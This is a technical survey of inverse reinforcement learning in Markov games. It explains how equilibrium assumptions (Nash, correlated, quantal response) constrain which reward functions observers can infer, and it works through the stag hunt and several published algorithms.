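# Equilibrium-constrained inverse reinforcement learning in Markov games

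## Markov games, equilibrium and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would be a good way of pursuing. Equilibrium-constrained IRL extends this to several interacting agents. The observer assumes that their joint behaviour is an equilibrium, which roughly means that each agent's behaviour is a sensible response to everyone else's, and looks for rewards that would make it one.

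The observer has a record of states and the agents' joint actions, and must infer each agent's reward function. The record doesn't include rewards, so the observer has to assume something about how the agents choose. For example, suppose two hunters go after a stag together. If each did what was best for itself given the other's choice, then each gets at least as much reward from hunting stag as from hunting hare when the other hunts stag. If a chief gave both their orders to maximize the total catch, then only the total has to be the highest available, and one hunter may have been better off doing something else. If they tossed coins to decide, their actions are no evidence of what they wanted. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) state in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the observer must know beforehand which kind of joint play the agents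 are engaged in, because their actions do not reveal it.

An observer could treat all the other agents as part of the environment instead of modeling the game. Lin and colleagues use financial trading to show when this works. In a market with very many traders, individual moves largely cancel out, so one trader can reasonably model the rest as random background. This fails when a few dominant traders react to each other.

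### Markov games

A Markov game is a process with states in which several agents act at once. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", a name still in use. In state $s$, each of $n$ agents picks an action $a_i$, forming the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function and receives $R_i(s,a)$, and the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is a matrix game, the payoff table of elementary game theory.

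A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes each action in each state. A joint policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ does the same for joint actions; if the agents randomise independently, it is the product of their individual policies. The subscript $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. Agent $i$'s value is the total reward it can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

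$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The Q-function is the same quantity when the first joint action is already settled:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

Every agent's value depends on every agent's policy, so there is no one number that the group is jointly maximising. But hold all the policies except agent $i$'s fixed, and the game collapses into an ordinary one-agent problem. The other agents become a source of randomness, and averaging over their actions gives agent $i$ its own reward and transition probabilities:

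$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

An optimal policy in this reduced problem is a best response to the others' policies. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the reduction is exact while those policies stay fixed but fails once the others are learning too. Equilibrium-based IRL avoids this difficulty by assuming that all agents have finished learning before the observer starts watching.

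### The stag hunt

Two hunters choose at the same moment between stag and hare. A stag takes two people to bring down; anyone can catch a hare. Each hunter's payoff is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunts stag | 2 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 1 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues mention the same game, with the same numbers, as representative of a broad range of social cooperation problems. It has one state and one round, so the value and Q-function are just the payoffs.

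Write $R(\text{own action}, \text{partner's action})$ for a hunter's payoff and define two differences:

$$x = R(\text{stag},\text{stag}) - R(\text{hare},\text{stag}), \qquad y = R(\text{stag},\text{hare}) - R(\text{hare},\text{hare}).$$

$x$ is what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and $y$ is the same gain when the partner hunts hare. The true values are $x = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $y = 0 - 1 = -1$. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, the expected gain from choosing stag is $qx + (1-q)y$, which here is $2q - 1$. A hunter should hunt stag exactly when the partner is more likely than not to do so.

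### Recovering one agent's reward

The field's usual starting point is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that a single agent acts optimally in a Markov decision process and characterised the set of all rewards for which its policy is optimal. Two of their three algorithms take the whole policy as input, while the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories.

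Ng and Russell also recognised that many rewards can make the observed policy optimal, a problem the field still faces. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same. They proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as sharply as possible, which a linear program can do efficiently. Others put a prior probability over rewards and take the most probable one given the data. Both methods add a criterion for choosing a reward because the observed behaviour alone can't distinguish between the candidates.

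A subtler ambiguity goes by the name of potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward, at every move from $s$ to $s'$, the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a long run, successive terms cancel, and the discounted total comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the agent's starting state. This shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent that values only reaching a goal therefore behaves the same as one that also gains a bonus for each step towards the goal and loses it for each step away. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that apart from shaping and multiplication by a positive number, no change to the reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

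*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) showed that shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a game when each agent has its own potential $\Phi_i$. Shaping lowers agent $i$'s Q-function by $\Phi_i(s)$ for every joint action, so comparisons between actions in a state do not change. The same reasoning applies to the other two equilibrium concepts below. In the one-round stag hunt, shaping can only add a constant to a hunter's payoffs, which does not change $x$ and $y$.

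### From one agent to many

The first extension of IRL to several agents did not use equilibrium. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues studied four traffic signals at neighbouring intersections. Although the abstract describes the signals' behaviour as uncoordinated, the method assumes a central mediator that picks the joint action to maximise a weighted sum of the signals' rewards. This assumption reduces the problem to single-agent IRL, with the mediator as the agent and joint actions as its actions. Each signal had 81 states, so the four together had about 40 million. To avoid working with that many states, they weighted the signals equally and solved a separate problem for each.

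They generated about 15,000 state-action pairs per signal from hand-written priority rules, inferred rewards, and trained a controller on those rewards. The number of waiting vehicles rose steeply over time under the original rules but stayed nearly constant under the learned controller. This shows the practical advantage of inferring a reward over copying the policy, which would have reproduced the jams. It is weaker evidence that the inferred rewards were correct, because the demonstrations came from rules that had no reward function to compare with.

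A mediator can reduce one agent's reward to increase the total. Independent agents will not accept that, and competitors have no common total to increase. The observer needs a different definition of good behavior for both.

### Nash, correlated and quantal response equilibrium

A solution concept is the rule that determines which joint behaviour counts as the outcome of a game. It replaces the optimality criterion used with a single agent. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out that optimality alone is not enough when each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies.

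John Nash proposed the equilibrium named after him in 1950. It consists of independent policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. For every agent $i$, state $s$ and alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

The stag hunt has three equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, both go for hare, or each tosses a fair coin to choose. At $q = 1/2$ the advantage $2q - 1$ is zero, so each hunter is indifferent between the two options. When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine which one the agents play. This is the problem of equilibrium selection.

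Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Here $\pi$ is a distribution over joint actions that need not factor into separate policies. One can picture a mediator who draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its own part. Unlike Natarajan and colleagues' mediator, this one has no power to enforce anything, and so no agent may gain by departing from the action it is recommended. For every state, agent, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

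$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s)\,\big[\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i}) - Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i',a_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Hunters who both go for stag on clear mornings and hare on cloudy ones satisfy this condition. They always hunt the same animal, and if half the mornings are clear, their average payoff is 1.5 each. If each hunter flipped a separate fair coin instead, they would choose different animals half the time and average 1. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so assuming a correlated equilibrium is the weaker assumption.

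Both concepts forbid mistakes. If the equilibrium is "always stag", one stray hare hunt in the data contradicts it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 to make room for error. It consists of mutually consistent noisy policies in which better actions are more likely but not certain. In the logit form, which is the standard one,

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i')/\tau\big)},$$

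where $\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$ is the Q-function averaged over the other agents' actions. The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of noise: near zero the agents almost always choose a best response, and at very high values they choose almost uniformly. (Some work on Markov games adds a bonus for randomness to future rewards inside $Q$. In a one-round game this makes no difference.)

In the stag hunt, if both hunters choose stag with probability $p$, the condition becomes $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(2p-1)/\tau})$. At $\tau = 1$ the only solution is $p = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.25$ it has three solutions, at about 0.979, 0.5 and 0.021, which approximate the three Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that enough noise guarantees a single QRE. In this game, that requires a temperature $\tau$ of at least 0.5. Below that, the problem of selecting among equilibria returns.

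### What an observer can hope to recover

Once the observer picks a solution concept, the constraints above become conditions on the unknown rewards. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed joint policy satisfies that concept. Freihaut and Ramponi define it this way for Nash equilibrium in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extending the definition from single-agent work. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to harmless changes, such as an added constant.

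Games add an ambiguity about rewards that single-agent problems do not have. A hunter controls only its own action, so adding an amount to its payoff that depends solely on the *partner's* action changes none of its choices. For example, subtracting 2 from both payoffs in the column where the partner hunts stag gives a game in which hunting stag together yields 0 each and hunting hare together still yields 1 each. The values $x = 1$ and $y = -1$ are unchanged, and so are the equilibria under all three concepts. But the hunters are better off hunting stag together in the original game and hare together in the new one. An observer who knows $x$ and $y$ exactly can therefore predict how each hunter will respond to the other but cannot tell which outcome the two would prefer.

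For many purposes the responses are enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives up on exact recovery and looks for a reward that induces approximately the same best responses as the true one. A common yardstick for such weaker aims is the Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone from a joint policy:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi, R) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \big[\, V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi} \,\big].$$

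The Nash gap is the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare, either would gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 1. To test an inferred reward, one computes an equilibrium under it and measures that equilibrium's Nash gap under the true reward.

### The covert saboteur

A covert saboteur is a team member whose reward opposes the team's without its teammates knowing. In the stag hunt, this could be a hunter who wants the partner to go home with nothing. This hunter's $x$ is negative, meaning it prefers hare precisely when the partner has committed to the stag.

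Someone watching the team would want to know that reward because the actions alone are ambiguous. A hunter who chases a hare while the partner waits for the stag may have slipped, doubted that the partner would turn up, or meant the hunt to fail. These explanations call for different responses. A doubter returns to the stag once it trusts the partner, whereas a saboteur can use the partner's trust to make the hunt fail. Knowing the sign of $x$ would distinguish the doubter from the saboteur, which counting hare hunts cannot do. The reward also helps predict behavior in situations the team has not yet met, including ones in which a saboteur that has cooperated so far would stop.

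The teammates respond to the partner they believe they have, so their joint play need not be an equilibrium of the true rewards. The closest work to this setting studies teams whose members must guess one another's goals. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) infer each member's reward without assuming that teammates know each other's goals at the outset, though the teams they consider are collaborative.

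## Assuming the agents play a Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium extends optimality from one agent to several with very few extra assumptions. Each agent does as well as it can against what the others do. The observer doesn't have to assume that a mediator coordinates the agents, as in a correlated equilibrium, or estimate how noisy their choices are, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Nash equilibrium reasonably describes competitors who can't coordinate but know each other's habits well, such as firms in an established market.

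The assumption also splits the inverse problem into a separate problem for each agent. Whether agent $i$ could gain by deviating depends on its own reward and on the other agents' behaviour, which the observer can see. The observer can therefore test a candidate reward for agent $i$ by comparing $i$'s behaviour with its alternatives, without inferring the other agents' rewards.

### The constraints

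Suppose the observer knows the joint policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities $P$. Stack agent $i$'s unknown rewards, one for each state and joint action, into a vector $r_i$. Let $B$ be the matrix that averages over joint actions in each state using the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, and let $G = BP$ hold the resulting probabilities of moving from one state to another. Agent $i$'s value in a state is its average reward there plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next:

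$$V_i = B r_i + \gamma G V_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_i = (I - \gamma G)^{-1} B r_i.$$

Freihaut and Ramponi write the values in the same matrix form. The inverse in that form exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It sums rewards over all future steps, so value is linear in reward.

Now let agent $i$ take some action $a_i$ for one step and then return to its policy, while the others carry on as before. Write $B^{a_i}$ and $G^{a_i}$ for the same two matrices when agent $i$ plays $a_i$. The deviation is worth $B^{a_i} r_i + \gamma G^{a_i} V_i$, and at an equilibrium this can't exceed $V_i$ in any state. Substituting the formula for $V_i$ gives

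$$\Big[(B - B^{a_i}) + \gamma\,(G - G^{a_i})(I - \gamma G)^{-1} B\Big]\, r_i \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } a_i.$$

The first difference is what the agent loses immediately by deviating, and the second is what it loses later by ending up in worse states. Checking one-step deviations is enough, because a standard result of dynamic programming shows that if no one-step deviation benefits the agent, deviating for more steps doesn't either.

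Everything inside the large brackets is known, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can solve them. But there are fewer inequalities than unknowns. With two agents, five actions each and 100 states, each agent has 2,500 unknown rewards and 500 inequalities. The zero reward satisfies them all, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies them.

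The inequalities must also hold in states that play never reaches, where the observer has no record of what the agents would do. Methods that work from recorded play have to estimate the policy in those states or leave those inequalities out.

### An explicit formula for pure equilibria

When every agent plays one definite action in each state, the whole feasible reward set has a simple form. Write $a^*(s)$ for the equilibrium joint action. Every feasible reward for agent $i$ is

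$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') - c_i(s,a),$$

where $V_i$ can be any function of the state and $c_i$ meets the following conditions:

- $c_i(s,a) = 0$ if everyone plays the equilibrium action.
- $c_i(s,a) \ge 0$ if agent $i$ alone departs from it.
- $c_i(s,a)$ can be any number, positive or negative, if anyone else departs from it.

The two terms in $V_i$ are potential shaping, with $\Phi = -V_i$, so they don't affect the agent's choices. The term $c_i$ is how much return the agent loses by deviating from the equilibrium, and it contains all the strategic information.

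To see why the formula works, add the discounted future value back to the reward. The Q-function comes out as $V_i(s) - c_i(s,a)$. It equals $V_i(s)$ when everyone plays the equilibrium action, so $V_i$ really is the agent's value, and it is no higher when agent $i$ deviates alone. Conversely, any reward that makes $a^*$ an equilibrium has this form, with $c_i$ equal to the gap between value and Q-function. (If rewards have to stay within fixed bounds, some choices of $V_i$ and $c_i$ drop out.)

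The third condition applies to most joint actions. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions per state. The equilibrium fixes $c_i$ at one of them, restricts its sign at four and leaves it free at the other 20. With three such agents, $c_i$ is free at 120 of the 125 joint actions. Freihaut and Ramponi make the same point for two players, noting that if player 2 always plays $b$, the constraints compare player 1's rewards only against $b$.

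Suppose the observer of the stag hunt only sees both hunters go for stag. A hunter would lose $x$ by switching to hare while its partner kept hunting stag, so equilibrium play implies $x \ge 0$. The other difference, $y$, involves only outcomes in which the partner hunts hare, so the data don't constrain it. The observations fit the true hunter, with $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, but they also fit a hunter that prefers stag whatever the partner does, with $x = y = 1$, and one that is indifferent, with $x = y = 0$. Observing the same behaviour on more mornings would not distinguish between these three.

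A mixed equilibrium gives equalities, because an agent only randomises between actions that are worth the same to it. If each hunter tosses a fair coin, then $x/2 + y/2 = 0$, or $y = -x$. This condition is tighter, but it still allows $x = -1$ and $y = 1$, which describes hunters who prefer to chase different animals.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Early algorithms accepted these constraints and added a rule for picking a single reward. Reddy and colleagues (2012) carried over Ng and Russell's idea of separating the observed policy from its alternatives as sharply as possible, and applied it agent by agent. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, describe the method as a loop. It starts with a guess at the rewards, computes a Nash equilibrium under them and adds the resulting policies to a growing list of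 alternatives. It then looks for rewards that make each agent's demonstrated policy beat the listed alternatives while the other agents keep to their demonstrated policies. For agent $i$, with $\pi^E$ for the demonstrated joint policy and $\pi^j$ for the $j$-th alternative, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{s}\, p\Big(V_i^{\pi^E}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i^j,\,\pi_{-i}^E)}(s)\Big), \qquad p(z) = \begin{cases} z & z \ge 0\\ 2z & z < 0\end{cases}$$

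less a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The function $p$ counts a violation of equilibrium double. The new rewards then go back to the start of the loop.

If the only observed behavior in the stag hunt is both players hunting stag, maximizing this objective raises $x$ as far as the penalty allows. The objective doesn't depend on $y$, because every comparison assumes the partner hunts stag, so the penalty or the starting guess determines the value of $y$. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on two-agent games on a 3×3 grid, in which each agent had its own cells to reach and to avoid. The method solves for a new equilibrium on every pass, which takes a lot of computation in much larger games.

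Lin, Beling and Cogill, in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (2017), took a Bayesian route. The observer begins with a prior probability over rewards, which expresses what it already believes about the game, and looks for the most probable reward under which every demonstrated action is optimal. With a Gaussian prior this is a quadratic program: it finds the reward closest to the prior's mean, with distance measured by the prior's covariance, subject to the linear Nash constraints. They tested it on simulated one-against-one soccer, on grids of 4×5 and 5×5 cells, where the chance of scoring depended on the players' positions. (Lin, Adams and Beling later worked out five variants for general-sum games.)

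Rewards are easier to infer in zero-sum games for two reasons. One player's reward is the negative of the other's, so both players' equilibrium conditions constrain the same unknown rewards. And although a zero-sum game can have several equilibria, all of them give the players the same values, so it matters less which one the observer saw. Even so, at a pure equilibrium where each player has five actions, 16 of the 25 rewards in a state are unconstrained and have to come from the prior, compared with 20 of 25 for each player in a general-sum game.

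### One single-agent problem per agent

Since agent $i$'s constraints don't involve the other agents' rewards, an observer can hold the other agents at their observed policies and run single-agent IRL on agent $i$. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method. The method first estimates every agent's policy from the demonstrations by training a model to predict actions from states. Then, for each of the $N$ agents, it treats the others as part of the environment and infers a reward. It never solves the full game, which is usually the slowest part of a multi-agent method.

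The single-agent algorithm must have a property that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. This means that, under every reward in the allowed class, any policy that is optimal for the inferred reward must earn within $\varepsilon$ of what the demonstrated policy earns. The property rules out the zero reward, under which very bad policies would also be optimal. It also ensures that each agent's demonstrated policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of its best response under its own inferred reward, so the demonstrated joint policy is by definition an equilibrium of the inferred rewards to within $\varepsilon$.

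The converse, that policies trained on the inferred rewards form an approximate equilibrium of the *true* game, is more useful to an observer but harder to guarantee. Fu and colleagues prove it for matrix games, with an error of at most $2N\varepsilon$. They replace the demonstrated policies with the learned ones one agent at a time, and each replacement changes any agent's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. This argument fails in a Markov game, because replacing one agent's policy also changes which states the others face. The initial policy estimates can also add a large error. If each estimate is off by at most $c$ in total variation (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, the extra error can reach $2 r_{\max} N c/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $20{,}000\, r_{\max} N c$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

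Fu and colleagues nonetheless tried the method on Keep-Away, a Markov game in which one agent moves towards a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They compared it with copying the agents' actions directly and with MAGAIL, which Song, Ren and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. MAGAIL trains policies to imitate the demonstrators while a classifier learns to distinguish imitation from demonstration, and the classifier's score serves as the reward. It needs a solver for the full game and assumes that the equilibrium is unique. Its main product is the imitating policy. The reward can be uninformative after successful training, because a classifier that can no longer distinguish the two gives everything the same score.

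The Nash gap under the true rewards was 0.032 for direct copying, 0.033 for MAGAIL and 0.067 for Fu and colleagues' method. It was 41.3 for random policies and 0.011 for the demonstrators. Fu and colleagues regard the three methods as roughly equal, but the payoffs look less equal. The first agent earned −3.84 in the demonstrations and −6.50 under their method, with wide variation between runs, while the other two methods stayed close to the demonstrated payoff. A small Nash gap means that play is near some equilibrium, which may not be the one in the demonstrations.

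The inferred rewards have a more basic limitation. Single-agent IRL treats the other agents as background, so the reward it returns for agent $i$ doesn't depend on their actions at all. In the stag hunt it would learn from joint stag hunting that stag is better than hare, and would apply this whatever the partner does. That amounts to setting $y$ equal to $x$, when the true values have opposite signs. Fu and colleagues found the same thing in Chicken, where two drivers approach an intersection and each wants to go straight if the other swerves. From demonstrations in which the first driver swerved and the second went straight, their method inferred that the first driver simply likes swerving and the second simply likes going straight. The demonstrated behaviour is an equilibrium of these rewards, but the conflict between the drivers has vanished. (Other rewards in the feasible set can go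 wrong in the opposite direction, by creating equilibria that the true game lacks.)

Errors of this kind do no harm until the other agents change. To measure the harm, Fu and colleagues simulated a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Four bidders valued the item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. After inferring the first bidder's reward, they lowered the other three averages by 1 and let everyone settle into a new equilibrium. A bidder with the true reward earned 0.464. One that kept its old bidding strategy earned 0.386, and one that followed a reward inferred as a flexible neural network earned 0.366, so in this test inferring a reward this way was no better than copying behaviour. A third approach assumed that a bidder's reward is its valuation minus its payment, and inferred only the average valuation. That bidder earned 0.458, because the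 rules of the auction supplied the information about the reward that the equilibrium data couldn't.

### A contest between rewards and deviations

The Nash constraints require that the largest gain from deviating be zero. One can also treat that gain as something to minimise, which opens the problem to the gradient methods that train neural networks. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, set it up as a contest. One side, the stabilizer, chooses parameters $\theta$ of the reward functions. The other side, the destabilizer, chooses a deviation $\pi_i'$ for each agent. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, the problem is

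$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\pi'}\; \sum_i \Big[\, u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i};\theta) - u_i(\pi;\theta)\,\Big].$$

The destabilizer selects the deviations with the largest total gain to the agents under the current rewards, and the stabilizer adjusts the rewards to reduce that gain. The maximum total gain is never negative, since the destabilizer can leave every agent's policy unchanged, and it is zero exactly when the observed policy $\pi$ is an equilibrium. It is closely related to the Nash gap, which is the largest of the agents' individual gains rather than their sum. The algorithm takes small steps, changing the rewards to lower the total gain and the deviations to raise it, and returns the average of the parameters across steps.

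How well this works depends on what the observer can compute. In the simpler case, the observer has an exact oracle that returns every agent's payoff and its gradient for any joint policy. If each agent's payoff is also concave in its own strategy, and the gain from any given deviation is convex in $\theta$, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of a solution in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps. Matrix games with the payoffs themselves as parameters satisfy both conditions. Under these conditions, the rewards that explain a given equilibrium form a convex set, and finding them is easy. By contrast, a game's equilibria can form a disconnected set, and finding one is PPAD-complete in general, which makes an efficient algorithm unlikely.

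In a Markov game, payoffs depend on long random sequences of events, and an exact oracle is rarely available. Goktas and colleagues instead assume a simulator that generates sample runs, along with the gradients of rewards and transition probabilities. They prove convergence in polynomial time, provided that the deviating policies can represent every best response and that following the gradient leads to the best one. But the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, which is 10 billion at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before counting another factor for states that are hard to reach. The result is therefore more a proof that the problem is tractable in principle than a prediction of practical running time.

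The guarantee weakens again if the observer has only samples of play and not the policy. The algorithm must then find rewards and an equilibrium that together reproduce the samples, and this includes the hard forward problem. Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point here, which small changes cannot improve but which may not be a solution.

The experiments test the exact version on several kinds of synthetic games, with 500 games of each kind. In the Fisher markets, sellers set prices and buyers spend fixed budgets on goods. The buyers may treat the goods as substitutes (linear), need them in fixed proportions (Leontief) or spend a fixed share of the budget on each (Cobb–Douglas). Their "types" are the parameters that describe these tastes. Cournot firms compete by choosing quantities and Bertrand firms by choosing prices. Exploitability is the total amount that players could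 still gain by deviating under the inferred parameters.

| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher market, linear | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Fisher market, linear | Budgets and types | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Fisher market, Leontief | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Fisher market, Leontief | Budgets and types | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Fisher market, Cobb–Douglas | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
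| Fisher market, Cobb–Douglas | Budgets and types | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot | Market parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand | Market parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

The second row is the most informative because the inferred parameters explain the observed behaviour almost perfectly, yet they are the true ones in only 12% of games. In the Leontief markets, the optimisation itself performed poorly because the payoffs have kinks where no gradient exists.

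Goktas and colleagues also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers and consumers, and fitted the model to hourly prices and total demand. The model's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. They report final training and test periods that both include 2018, so the test data weren't fully held out. Nobody knows the traders' true rewards, so good forecasts are only indirect evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

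### Estimating the whole feasible set

An observer could report every reward that fits instead of choosing one. Someone who knows more, for example that the game is symmetric, could narrow the set down later. But the observer usually has to estimate the policy from a finite record of play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how long that record must be for matrix games with two players, $n$ actions each, and payoffs between −1 and 1. The players repeat the same equilibrium strategies independently in every round. The observer must return a set of payoffs that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, lies within $\epsilon$ of the true feasible set in Hausdorff distance, meaning that every payoff function in either set has one in the other that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in any entry.

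If the equilibrium is exact, no finite record is long enough in general to determine the feasible set. Suppose the partner in the stag hunt always hunts stag. A hunter that also always hunts stag must have $x \ge 0$, so its feasible set is a range of values. A hunter that randomises, even if it goes for hare only once in a million mornings, must be indifferent between stag and hare, so its feasible set is the single point $x = 0$. A record of a thousand mornings will almost certainly look the same for both hunters.

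Barbara and colleagues give two ways out. One is to assume that any action a player uses at all has probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. The number of rounds required is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action the agents use. For an action with probability 1%, about 300 rounds give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second term is the number of further rounds needed to estimate the probabilities accurately enough, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

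The other way out is to let the players be slightly wrong. In an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. If the hunter goes for hare with probability $\pi$ while the partner always hunts stag, the condition becomes

$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-\pi} \;\le\; x \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.01$, the upper limit is 10, far above any difference the payoffs allow, so an occasional hare no longer rules out the true value $x = 1$. The set now changes smoothly as $\pi$ shrinks to zero, instead of jumping. If the hunter went for hare on a fifth of mornings, the upper limit would be 0.5, and the observer would have to either underestimate how much the hunter cares about the stag or allow a larger $\alpha$.

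The number of rounds required is now on the order of $(n + \log(1/\delta))/(\epsilon^2\alpha)$, so a small tolerance requires many rounds. The difficulty comes from actions with probabilities close to $\alpha$, where the limit $\alpha/\pi$ is sensitive to small errors in $\pi$. Estimating such a probability to within a fraction $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of the action, which is played only about once every $1/\alpha$ rounds.

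Barbara and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than these rates in the worst case, and that a simple algorithm achieves them (for approximate equilibria, once $\epsilon$ is small enough). This algorithm counts how often each player takes each action, and returns all payoffs for which those frequencies form an exact or approximate equilibrium. The results cover zero-sum and general-sum games, but not games with several states or players who are still learning. Even a perfect estimate of the set doesn't make it smaller, so $y$ stays free in the stag hunt.

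### When the agents make mistakes

Real players make mistakes, and under an exact Nash constraint each mistake counts as evidence about rewards. If a player hunts hare once by mistake, the constraint forces $x = 0$. An observer can instead look for the rewards under which players would gain least by deviating from the observed play, without requiring that gain to be zero.

Wang and Klabjan did this in 2018 for two-player zero-sum games. Let $f^*$ and $g^*$ be the players' equilibrium strategies under a candidate reward $R$, and $f^E$ and $g^E$ their demonstrated ones. In a zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. So if the demonstrators are imperfect, $f^*$ will earn something extra against $g^E$, and $g^*$ will concede less than usual to $f^E$. The method chooses the reward that makes these two margins smallest in total:

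$$\min_R\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\, V^{(f^*,\,g^E)}(s) - V^{(f^E,\,g^*)}(s) \,\Big].$$

The algorithm alternates between training neural networks towards the equilibrium of the current reward and adjusting the reward to shrink the margins. Demonstrations don't cover every state, so the algorithm uses a demonstrated action only for the first step of each simulated game and follows the equilibrium strategies after that. A reward of zero everywhere would make both margins zero, so the algorithm needs a penalty term to exclude it.

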